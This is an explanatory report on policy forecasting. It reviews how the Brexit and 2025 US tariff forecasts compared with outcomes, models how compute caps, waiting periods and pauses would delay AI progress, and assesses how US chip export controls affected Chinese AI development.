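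That prediction was the most prominent part of the forecast, but it depended on very small numbers. According to City AM's *Brexit could cut sterling by 15 per cent and cost 800k jobs*, output in the milder scenario fell by 0.1% in each of four quarters and then grew by 0.2% in each of the next four. Andrew Lilico fairly objected in *The Spectator* that falls of 0.2%, zero, 0.2% and zero would have meant the same lost output with no recession. The forecast of a 3.6% loss of GDP is more informative about the expected damage and easier to compare with later estimates.

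### Errors of size, timing and policy

Compared with the Born estimate, the milder scenario overstated the GDP loss by a factor of 1.4 to 2.1, and the severe scenario by a factor of at least 2.4.

Forecasts made after the Brexit vote were more accurate about total growth than earlier ones, but they still got the timing of the slowdown wrong. Full Fact's *How accurate have Brexit forecasts been since the referendum?* (2018) reports an analysis by the Institute for Fiscal Studies. Before the vote, forecasters who assumed that Britain would stay in the EU predicted average growth of 6.5% in total between 2015 and 2018. After the vote, the average forecast fell to 4.4%, and the economy actually grew by 4.9%. The later forecasts had growth dropping sharply in 2017 and recovering in 2018, but it slowed gradually. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's official forecaster, predicted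 about 5.3% and later judged that its first forecast after the vote had done "remarkably well" on growth.

The Treasury had also assumed that interest rates would stay fixed and that taxes and spending would respond only automatically. But in August 2016 the Bank of England cut its interest rate and began buying more bonds. Holding policy fixed is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of the vote, but readers who wanted to know what would happen also needed a forecast of the Bank's response. Some of the apparent error in size therefore came from the assumption about policy. Measuring how much would require rerunning the Treasury's model with the actual interest rates, as the Bank's staff later did for their own inflation forecasts.

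Britain's exit also took longer than the period the forecast covered. The government began the formal process in March 2017, Britain left in January 2020, and the new trade rules applied only from January 2021. Sterling had fallen right after the referendum, so for more than four years exporters had a cheaper currency and the same access to the European market. The Treasury had warned that long negotiations would do more damage by prolonging uncertainty. The negotiations did prolong it, but they also delayed the new trade barriers.

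The Treasury estimated the effect of uncertainty from past episodes, most of which were short, but uncertainty about Brexit lasted for years. In Bloom and colleagues' survey of firms, just under 40% named Brexit among their three largest sources of uncertainty after the vote, and about 55% did in early 2019. The share didn't fall consistently below 40% until the second quarter of 2021. As with Lucas' tax credit, firms' response to uncertainty may depend on how long they expect it to last. A firm that expects clarity in six months can postpone an investment, while one that expects years of argument may go ahead anyway or cancel it. This is one possible reason the damage built up slowly.

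### The long-run forecasts

The Treasury's long-run forecasts, from April 2016, depended on what kind of agreement replaced EU membership. A minister's answer to Parliament, in UKPOL's *Lord Green of Deddington* (2016), gives the central estimates for three options: staying in the European Economic Area (EEA), which keeps most of the single market; negotiating a bilateral deal; and trading under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules alone. The table compares them with other forecasts and later estimates.

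| Forecast or estimate | Loss of GDP | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treasury, EEA | 3.8% | 2030 |
| Treasury, bilateral deal | 6.2% | 2030 |
| Treasury, WTO rules | 7.5% | 2030 |
| Average of forecasts collected by the IMF in 2016 | about 4% | long run |
| OBR (loss of productivity) | about 4% | after 15 years |
| Bloom and colleagues | 4–6% | 2021 |
| Bloom and colleagues | 6–8% | 2025 |

Britain ended up with a bilateral deal, so the relevant Treasury forecast is a 6.2% loss. The economy had lost about that much five years early if Bloom and colleagues are right, but the Treasury was too pessimistic if the OBR is right. The Treasury's forecasts for different agreements varied almost as much as these estimates of the outcome do. Someone who correctly predicted the vote but expected Britain to stay in the EEA would have forecast a loss 2.4 points smaller, even with a perfect model of trade.

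Bloom and colleagues reach their upper figure by comparing Britain's GDP per head with that of 33 other countries. They weight the countries in five ways, which give losses from 6% to 10% and average 8%. One of the higher estimates is based on a 61% weight for the United States, which grew quickly, while the lowest is based mostly on large, nearby European economies, which Brexit may also have hurt.

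The lower figure comes from comparing British firms with each other. The researchers averaged six measures of each firm's ties to the EU before the vote, such as its exports and its share of EU workers, and estimated

growth of firm i in year t = β × (EU exposure of i) × (1 after the vote, 0 before) + firm effect + year effect

After the vote, investment at a firm with average exposure grew 1.7 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have with no exposure. Adding up the effects on investment, jobs and productivity across firms and years gives a GDP loss of 6%. This method separates Brexit from the pandemic better, because the two affected different firms. But it assumes that firms with no direct ties to the EU were unaffected, so it misses any losses they suffered when their customers or suppliers did badly.

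In *What the NBER gets wrong on the 'Economic Impact of Brexit'*, Julian Jessop accepts that Brexit had costs but calls the 8% figure "almost entirely wrong". Economists disagree much less about the direction of the effect. In the Clark Center's 2026 survey, *Brexit*, 90% of its US panel of economists and 95% of its European panel, weighted by confidence, agreed that UK growth had been substantially lower than it would have been inside the EU. Politis' *Ten Years On, Brexit Has Left Britain Poorer and More Divided* quotes Charlie Bean, who reviewed the Treasury's short-run forecasts in 2016. Bean now thinks the government overstated the short-term danger but was right about the long term.

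Forecasters could get the total loss from Brexit right without understanding what would cause it. Most of them expected the losses to come from higher trade barriers. Yet Bloom and colleagues cite evidence that goods trade with the EU fell only after the new rules began in 2021, when they estimate GDP was already 4–6% lower. They attribute much of the earlier loss to uncertainty, weaker investment and the time managers spent preparing. The average 2016 forecast of about 4% therefore looks accurate after five years partly because losses the forecasters had left out made up for expected trade losses that had barely begun.

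The trade losses did come later. Springford and Spisak (2026) estimate in *The costs of separation* that Brexit has cut exports to the EU by about 12% and imports from it by 16%. If those losses are still lowering productivity, even a forecast that looked right in 2021 will have underestimated the economic damage.

### The US tariffs of April 2025

US tariff policy changed much faster than Britain's plans for leaving the EU. On 2 April 2025, President Trump announced a tariff of at least 10% on most imports, with higher rates for dozens of countries. JPMorgan raised its estimate of the chance of a recession that year from 40% to 60%, and warned that the tariffs would probably cause one if they stayed in place. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) cut its forecast for US growth in 2025 from 2.7% to 1.8% and put the chance of a US recession at about 40%.

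On 9 April, as the higher tariff rates took effect, Goldman Sachs made a recession its main forecast and put the probability at 65%. The same day, Trump paused most of those rates for 90 days, and Goldman almost at once withdrew the forecast and went back to 45%. The bank revised its forecast because the policy had changed, not because it had learned anything new about how tariffs affect the economy. A forecaster who gave a pause a 50% chance could have published 0.5 × 65 + 0.5 × 45 = 55% that morning and had less to revise.

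The tariffs kept changing. The rate on most Chinese goods reached 145% in April and fell to 30% in May under a truce, and over the summer the administration agreed lower rates with the EU, Japan and others. The IMF had tried to allow for such changes by replacing its usual baseline with a "reference forecast", which used only the measures announced by 4 April. The forecast came out on 22 April, almost two weeks after the pause began.

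The economy grew by a little over 2% in 2025, a rate between the IMF's January and April forecasts, and there was no recession. Output shrank slightly in the first quarter, when importers rushed to buy before the tariffs arrived, and then grew strongly in the next two quarters. The rush resembles the response to Lucas' temporary tax credit, because announcing a tariff in advance in effect gives buyers a temporary discount.

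These figures don't show whether the April forecasts overstated the harm from tariffs. The highest tariffs lasted only days or weeks, so the forecasts that assumed them were never properly tested. Tariffs still ended the year far higher than they began it, but heavy corporate spending on AI data centres raised growth for reasons unrelated to trade. A forecast of a 60% chance of recession leaves a 40% chance of none, so a single year without a recession is weak evidence against that forecast.

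In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law Trump had used for the April 2025 tariffs doesn't authorise tariffs at all. Trump announced a replacement under a different law the same day. Forecasters who had assumed in their 2026 growth forecasts that the 2025 tariffs would continue now had to estimate how much of them the new measure restored, and for how long. Importers had to guess too, and Lucas had warned that their responses would be hard to predict when the government was not following a rule they could learn.

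Bloom and colleagues see parallels between the tariffs and Brexit, since both raised trade barriers and left companies unsure about future rules. If the tariffs' effects build as slowly as Brexit's, growth in the first year is weak evidence of the eventual cost. On the estimates above, Britain's loss roughly doubled between 2018 and 2021 and then kept growing.

Two cases can't show how often old relationships survive a new policy. In both, the policy that arrived differed from the one in the forecast, and nobody could observe how the economy would have done without it. Both also concern trade, where economists had decades of evidence on the effects of barriers. Forecasters who have less evidence, or who face an untried kind of policy, could easily do worse.

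## How much would less computing power slow AI progress?

A cap on the computing power, or compute, that a company may use to develop AI has not been tried, so forecasters have to estimate its effect from models of how AI research works. Their estimates of the delay range from a few days to several years, partly because they consider different policies and partly because they disagree about whether compute is the main bottleneck or AI can speed up research without much more of it.

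### Why the time horizon might grow in step with compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive a simple rule: if compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon, which then takes twice as long to double. They start with an equation for the time horizon, Y:

Y = F(A × C)

C is the compute used to train a model and A is the efficiency of the training methods, so doubling the efficiency is worth as much as doubling the compute. Another equation describes how the methods improve:

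dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute researchers use for experiments. A larger λ means experiments help more, and a larger β means improvements become harder to find as methods get better. The rule follows in four steps, where g is the growth rate of each quantity.

1. Dividing the equation for methods by A shows that g_A is proportional to E^λ / A^β.
2. If E grows steadily, g_A settles at the rate that keeps this ratio constant, which is g_A = (λ/β) × g_E. With compute growing as fast as it does now, this takes only months.
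3. If a 1% rise in A × C lengthens the horizon by γ%, then g_Y = γ × (g_C + g_A).
4. If training and experiments keep constant shares of total research compute, both grow at its rate, g. Then g_Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.

Horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant. If γ stays constant, the horizon's growth will be proportional to the growth in compute. For OpenAI, the two grew at nearly the same rate, so a tenfold increase in compute accompanied a roughly tenfold increase in the horizon.

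Any two series that grow exponentially will look proportional, whether or not one causes the other. Whitfill and his co-authors therefore tested whether γ is constant in two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in compute but share training methods, which holds A fixed. If γ is constant, the horizon should rise in a straight line with training compute on logarithmic scales, with the same slope in both families.

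A single slope roughly fit all 30 data points. It explained 91% of the variation within each family and benchmark, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently the developers had used their compute. Ten times the training compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long. But the lines flattened somewhat at the top, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider two families decisive. The test also didn't cover the equation for methods, which accounts for about half of the predicted growth.

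### A slowdown without a policy

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. They forecast a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years, because more of the progress has to happen after the slowdown begins. If returns to compute diminish as the flattening lines suggest, the delays are longer, and a one-week horizon at 50% reliability would come seven years late instead of two.

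This slowdown has economic causes. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it, since companies have to build data centres, then power plants and eventually chip factories. At the recent pace, a company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to about 2035. A forecaster who adds a policy to this projection should therefore count as lost only the compute that companies could otherwise have obtained, because a cap above that level would have no effect.

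The forecast dates are already outdated. The best models reached a one-week horizon in November 2026. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a month (about 167 working hours) by the middle of 2027, before the projected slowdown starts.

The faster trend is also a problem for the rule. Whitfill and his co-authors used data in which the horizon doubled every seven months, and its growth rate has nearly doubled since then. If the rule still held, a company whose research compute used to grow fivefold a year would now need it to grow more than twentyfold a year. That seems unlikely, even if companies have moved many chips from other uses to research.

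### When AI does the research

The rule leaves out labour. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But they assumed that labour grows by 60% a year, as fast as OpenAI's staff, and AI labour could grow much faster. They say their forecasts hold only until the start of a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own software so quickly that progress accelerates without more hardware.

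METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence that AI labour already matters. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain why Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. They also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

However, training uses only part of a company's research compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Allowing for this lowers AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. The calculation uses the formula

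pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With labour unchanged, halving research compute would slow software progress by 27%, and cutting it to a tenth would slow progress by a factor of 2.8. AI labour can make up for some of this, but it also runs on chips, so a limit on research compute may reduce it too.

### A tenfold cut

A modified version of the AI Futures Project's model gives a larger effect. It covers takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating research to far surpassing human experts. In this model, if a company loses 90% of its research compute at the start of a stretch of takeoff, that stretch takes about six times as long as it would with compute held constant. The 80% range is 3.5 to 8 times.

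In this model, each day's training adds to a model's capability in proportion to that day's compute and the efficiency of the methods. A tenfold cut therefore reduces the rate of progress to a tenth at first, but leaves past training intact. Progress then partly recovers as the methods improve. It doesn't recover fully, because researchers have less compute for experiments and need better methods to reach the same capability with fewer chips. With λ and β as before, the takeoff is longer by a factor of about

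N = 10^((λ + β) / (1 + β))

If λ is 0.45, as in Tadepalli's formula, and β is 1.5, N is about 6. If β is 0.5, which means better methods stay easier to find, N is about 4.3. The model may understate the slowdown because it treats all progress as one continuous training run. In practice, companies sometimes start a new model from scratch, which is much harder with a tenth of the chips.

### Which advances would a cap have blocked?

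λ may be lower than these calculations assume. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 advances in pretraining, the initial stage of training on large amounts of text, that Meta used in Llama 3 or the Chinese company DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett estimated how many calculations the original experiments needed and how powerful the hardware was.

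Many advances needed little computing power. The inventors of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, ran their experiments on single machines with eight graphics chips. A quarter of the advances needed almost no computation because they produced the same results more efficiently, though testing them could require many chips at once. If a rule had limited researchers to eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, or to the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, about half of the advances would still have been possible. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone probably wouldn't dramatically slow the improvement of methods, and that US export controls are unlikely to do so in rival countries.

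There are good reasons to expect a larger effect. Among advances that needed substantial compute, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, a typical advance in 2028 will use around 1,000 H100s, so a cap that would have mattered little in the past could block many more advances. The study also omits failed experiments, later work to confirm that a method works at scale, and whatever companies keep secret. It counts a minor improvement the same as the transformer. On the other hand, researchers may use more compute because they have it. If chips were scarce, they would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner.

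A tenfold cut in compute would slow takeoff even if experiments needed none. With λ at zero and β at 1.5, the formula still gives a fourfold slowdown, because the company has less compute for training. Barnett's findings are therefore a stronger reason to doubt that caps would stop new methods than to doubt that they would slow AI progress.

### Anthropic's delay and the waiting periods

Companies and governments can also slow AI without reducing total compute. Anthropic, for example, delayed pretraining for at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). He calls six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than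 a few months apart.

Amodei's statement is compatible with Lifland's estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because Amodei is describing Anthropic's position in the race and Lifland is describing AI progress. A company can release its next model six weeks late and lose much less than six weeks of research.

During the delay, Anthropic's researchers can keep running experiments and improving existing models, then use what they learn when pretraining starts. The delay slows them mainly because they have to work without the new model for six more weeks. As a rough illustration, suppose the new model would make research 6% faster. Working without it for 42 days would then set research back by 42 × 0.06/1.06, or about 2.4 days. The setback would be larger if the new model were a bigger advance. Anthropic is also moving researchers from capabilities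 to safety work, according to a comment on StanislavKrym's post, but Lifland's figure covers only the pretraining delay.

A waiting period works differently, because it repeats with every model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes a speed limit on AI that improves AI among its proposals for legislation. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version voluntarily.

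Lifland estimates that applying Anthropic's 14-day wait throughout takeoff would cause a median delay of about two weeks to the Superhuman AI Researcher and about four weeks to TED-AI, a harder milestone. With a wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027, the delays would be about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. All these estimates have wide ranges. The longer wait would probably cause less delay in practice than he estimates, because he assumes that it applies to every small improvement, whereas Amodei's proposal covers only significantly more capable models.

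A simple equation shows why the later milestone slips by more than the wait itself. Let x be the pace of research, r its growth rate without a waiting period, and L the length of the wait. If the pace depends on models that are at least L old, then

dx/dt = r × x(t − L)

If the wait, L, is short, research becomes K times as fast about L × ln K later than it otherwise would. With a 14-day wait, research reaches 2.7 times its starting pace about two weeks late, and 7.4 times about four weeks late. The delay grows because each late generation of models makes the next one a little later.

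Under Whitfill's rule, a waiting period would not slow AI progress, because the rule doesn't include AI labour as an input. *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project that suggests a wait of about nine months, argues that people who doubt AI will soon speed up its own development can accept the policy because they should expect to lose little from it.

### Capping the share of compute for research

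Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, point out that a policy can slow AI only by reducing an input to research or making companies use it less efficiently. They propose capping the share of a company's compute that goes to making models more capable, and moving the rest to customers and safety research. In their example, a company starts with 64% of its compute in capabilities research, so a 15% cap would cut this by more than three quarters. They roughly estimate that this cap, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

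A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has little effect until AI does much of the research, so a forecaster can't describe either policy's effect with a single number of months. For example, a waiting period could leave a forecast for mid-2027 almost unchanged but still move one for 2028. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly prefer caps but would ideally combine the two.

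### Does lost progress come back?

Governments have often reversed recent restrictions within months, so a forecaster also needs to know what happens when a limit ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extremes and suggests that the truth lies somewhere between them. Companies might catch up to where they would have been without the limit, or they might resume at the old rate from where they stopped, which would delay all later progress by the length of the pause. The earlier example of a three-month stop assumed that companies made up none of the lost progress.

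Catching up requires that companies can use much more compute as soon as the rule ends. They can if they kept buying chips during the restriction, but not if the policy stopped the chips from being made. The rule also has to end suddenly, perhaps because it expires, a court strikes it down or the government fears a foreign rival. Progress returns more slowly if officials raise a cap gradually.

Whitfill's equations imply that a company whose research is interrupted later closes much of the gap. When research effort grows quickly, most of the research ever done is recent, so an old gap soon matters little. Suppose effort normally doubles every year, and a company stops all research for a year but keeps buying chips at the usual rate. When it resumes, its methods are a year behind. A year later they are five months behind, and after another year just over two months.

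AI Impacts gives two reasons why real companies would recover less. First, developers learn by building increasingly large models, so a very large training run will go better if they did one a tenth as large the year before. Second, progress brings in revenue, investment, talent and tools that speed up research, and a pause interrupts all of this. Losing AI tools will matter more as AI does more of the research.

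Some critics of pauses worry mainly that AI progress will speed up to catch up once a pause ends. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that a pause makes a sudden jump in capability more likely, and that such jumps cause most of the risk from misaligned AI. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* warns that a pause that ends too early may add no time in the most dangerous period and could even shorten it, and recommends caps that officials can adjust. Whether or not the safety argument holds, a forecast for the months just after a restriction ends should allow for unusually fast progress.

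### Comparing the estimates

The table gives the main estimates. They use different milestones, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Policy or event | Model | Assumed start | Estimated delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute growth slows for economic reasons | Whitfill and colleagues, without AI-driven research | About 2028 | One-month horizon four years later at 50% reliability, seven at 80% |
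| Research compute falls to a tenth | Modified AI Futures Project model | During takeoff | Rest of takeoff takes about six times as long |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | Larsen and Dean | January 2027 | Intelligence explosion about a year later |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | AI Futures Project model, from Lifland | January 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher about two months later, TED-AI 3.5 to 5 months |
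| Waiting period of 14 days | The same | Throughout takeoff | About two weeks and four weeks |
| Pretraining delay of six weeks | The same | November 2026 | Dangerous capabilities two to three days later |

The baseline forecast is often less certain than the estimated delay. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) changed the AI Futures Project's model so that AI improves more slowly at judging whether a measured gain has real value. This alone moved the forecast for TED-AI from June 2027 to February 2029, a bigger change than any of the waiting periods would make.

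To find out which kind of model is right, forecasters need to see how fast AI progresses when research compute and AI labour grow at different rates. If research compute grows steadily while AI does a growing share of the work, Whitfill's rule implies steady progress, while the AI Futures Project's model implies acceleration. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research AI performs and how the company allocates its compute. Forecasters could test these predictions if several companies regularly published such figures.

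A slowdown in compute would be an even better test. If research compute grew half as fast across the whole field, Whitfill's rule implies that the time horizon would take 7.2 months to double instead of 3.6. If growth on the Epoch Capabilities Index also halved, from 14 points a year to 7, the change should be detectable after about three new records, or five months. But if companies cut research compute because AI has started to speed up their research, the two effects will be hard to separate. A slowdown caused by an electricity shortage or a delay at a chip factory would give clearer evidence.

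## What chip export controls did to Chinese AI

Since October 2022, the US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. These controls are the nearest thing to a natural experiment on an abrupt policy change that cuts compute. Their effect is hard to measure because Chinese developers found other sources of compute, and there is no way to observe how they would have done without the controls.

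### Two forecasts from 2022

Suppose two people had forecast in October 2022 how far the best Chinese models would trail the best American ones, both starting from a lag of seven months. One extends both countries' trends, and so predicts that the lag will stay at seven months. The other expects capability to grow in proportion to compute, as in Whitfill's rule. If Chinese capability grows at a fraction k of the American rate, the lag after t years is

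lag = starting lag + (1 − k) × t

If the controls halved the growth of Chinese compute, k would be 0.5, and the lag would reach 31 months after four years.

By mid-2026 the lag was roughly four to eight months on broad measures, so extending the trend would have worked far better than the compute-based forecast. But that forecast may have misjudged China's chip supply while being right about how AI progress depends on compute. If the world's AI compute quadruples every year and China's share halves over three years, Chinese compute still grows 3.2-fold a year. Under the proportional rule, k is ln 3.2 / ln 4, or about 0.83, and the lag grows by only two months a year.

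### How much computing power China has

Researchers measure AI compute in H100-equivalents, or multiples of the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, just over 5% of the world total, and that their share had fallen. OpenAI alone had 1.7 million that year, up from 103,000 in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

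The 5% excludes smuggled chips and foreign capacity that Chinese companies rent. Summaries in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* put the smuggled chips at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of China's total. A separate estimate there, based on customs records, is that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the US.

Rented capacity is even less certain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates it at 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies would be renting less than they own at the low end, and would have access to about half the world's AI compute at the high end. The Federal Reserve (2026) also warns that data on computing clusters inside China are lower bounds.

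If the customs estimate is right, the US has about seven times as much compute as China. OpenAI's compute grew fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and at that rate a sevenfold difference equals about 17 months of growth. Chinese models are less than 17 months behind the frontier.

### How far behind the models are

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones on the ECI by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025. For 2026, the most careful tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. It tested V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek (CAISI 2026), and GLM-5.2, from DeepSeek's rival Z.ai (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). The blogger scaling01 estimated the lag of Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot announced in July (*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026).

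| Chinese models | Measure | Months behind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best models, 2023 to 2025 | ECI | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI's tests | 8 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI's tests | 6 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | ECI, preliminary score | 4 to 6 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 1 to 3 |

The choice of tests explains much of the variation. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some that developers could not have seen. CAISI belongs to the department that writes the chip rules, so it isn't disinterested, but fixing the tests beforehand limits how much that could bias the result.

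News reports often give the gap between US and Chinese models as a percentage, which is hard to interpret. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a gap of 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index in April. Three months later, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's figure. The two figures can't measure the same quantity, because 6% would not be a record low after 2.7%. A small difference in average scores can also hide a large difference in ability, since many models score above 90% on the easier tests. On CAISI's scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 460 points above V4 Pro, so its odds of solving a given task were about 13 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

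The gap also varies by subject. K3 beat the best American models at front-end coding, and Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) says it "all but erased" the American lead. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never reached the most serious kind of software exploit in 41 attempts, while the leading American models did so in 20 on average.

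Most of these lags measure how long ago an American model was as good as a current Chinese one. A forward-looking lag estimates how long Chinese developers will need to match today's best American model, which is longer if the Americans have recently jumped ahead. scaling01 estimated a forward-looking lag of 9 to 11 months for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company announced in April 2026 but did not release generally. The gap between publicly available models may have looked small in July partly because American companies were holding back their strongest models.

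### What Chinese developers report

Chinese developers have long complained about limited access to chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the business news site 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, never money. In their December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek's researchers attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to using less training compute than leading American developers. In January 2026, other industry leaders lowered expectations of overtaking the US, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026).

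After the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips, sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign compute. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the rule could delay it to early 2027 or later. These sources are anonymous, and blaming a late model on a chip shortage makes a developer look better than blaming its own mistakes. DeepSeek's researchers, however, had little to gain from admitting a weakness in their own model.

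### Why the cut was smaller than the rules suggest

Companies could buy chips before the rules took effect. Liang's hedge fund, which DeepSeek grew out of, had acquired about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the first controls. But stockpiles help for a limited time. If a company's compute needs quadruple each year, doubling its stock just before a ban covers six months of growth.

Nvidia also designed weaker chips that it could still sell. The H800, legal until October 2023, was about as fast as the H100 at calculation and differed mainly in exchanging data with other chips more slowly, so the controls did little to cut training compute in their first year. Gupta and Reddie (2026) point out in *The LLM Mirage* that DeepSeek and Tencent trained state-of-the-art models on chips that complied with the rules.

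Renting foreign data centres let Chinese developers use chips they could not import. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises a report in The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for building Kimi K3. Such renting was legal, and the 2022 controls were not written to stop it.

Chinese chips have replaced some of the lost imports. Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute once official Nvidia sales paused in 2025, at least by the chips' stated specifications. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. By 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory and to get 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte. Those ratios multiply to about 100, so Huawei's output would fall to around 1%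 of Nvidia's unless Huawei could obtain foreign memory.

Chinese chips also have less reliable software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. The food delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

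Some Chinese developers have trained their models on answers from more capable American ones, a technique called distillation that saves much of the compute needed to discover those answers. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of this, but analysts interviewed in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) said it isn't the only explanation for their progress. Distillation would also help keep the lag between Chinese and American models stable, because a follower gains more from it when the leader moves further ahead.

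Uneven enforcement, which let in the smuggled chips counted above, also made the cut smaller.

### A before-and-after comparison

Economists often estimate a policy's effect by comparing the change in the affected group with the change in a group that the policy didn't touch:

effect = (China after − China before) − (US after − US before)

The ECI can't be used to compare Chinese and American AI before and after the October 2022 controls, because Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries begins in 2023. The April 2025 licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip is a better candidate, since official Nvidia sales to China stopped for a while. The table compares the best public models on the ECI, with Epoch AI's score for OpenAI's o1 as the American starting point.

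| | January 2025 | End of 2025 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best US model | 142.7 | 154.0 | 160 |
| Best Chinese model | 139.3 | 145.3 | 155.5 |
| Apparent effect since January 2025 | | −5.4 | −1.1 |

The restriction seems to have set China back 5.4 points at the end of 2025, or more than four months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. By July 2026, the apparent setback was about one month, based on the scores scaling01 used. Epoch AI later gave the American model, Claude Fable 5, a score of 162.5, which would raise the setback to 3.6 points if Kimi K3's score stayed the same.

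An estimate that changes this much with one new release is not very reliable. The 90% range for the best Chinese model of 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, is 13 points wide, more than twice the larger effect. Developers also trained many of the 2025 models on chips they already owned, so part of any damage would appear later. Controls were already in place in January 2025, so the comparison can at most measure the effect of tightening them.

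The US is a poor comparison group too. Chips that Nvidia couldn't sell in China were available to American buyers, which may have sped up American progress, and that would appear in the formula as a Chinese loss. Distillation has the opposite effect, since better American models also help Chinese developers. The method is also valid only if both countries would have progressed equally fast without the restriction. But followers often catch up because they can see what works, and American companies had far more money to spend.

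### Did the controls fail or work?

People who think the controls failed point to the small gap between American and Chinese AI. Gupta and Reddie argue that Chinese developers could still advance through efficiency despite limits on hardware. Barnett likewise thinks rival states probably already have enough hardware to keep inventing better methods.

Supporters reply that the gap would have closed without the controls. Epoch AI's records partly support this. In the summer of 2025, Alibaba and OpenAI each released a downloadable model trained with almost the same amount of compute. Alibaba's scored 145.3 on the ECI and OpenAI's scored 139.6. If Chinese methods were that effective, more chips might have taken Chinese developers to the frontier. However, OpenAI's model was far from the company's best, and the compute figures exclude any compute a stronger model used to produce training material.

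The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would provide more compute than China could produce domestically until at least 2028 or 2029. It predicts that these sales would help Chinese companies close the gap.

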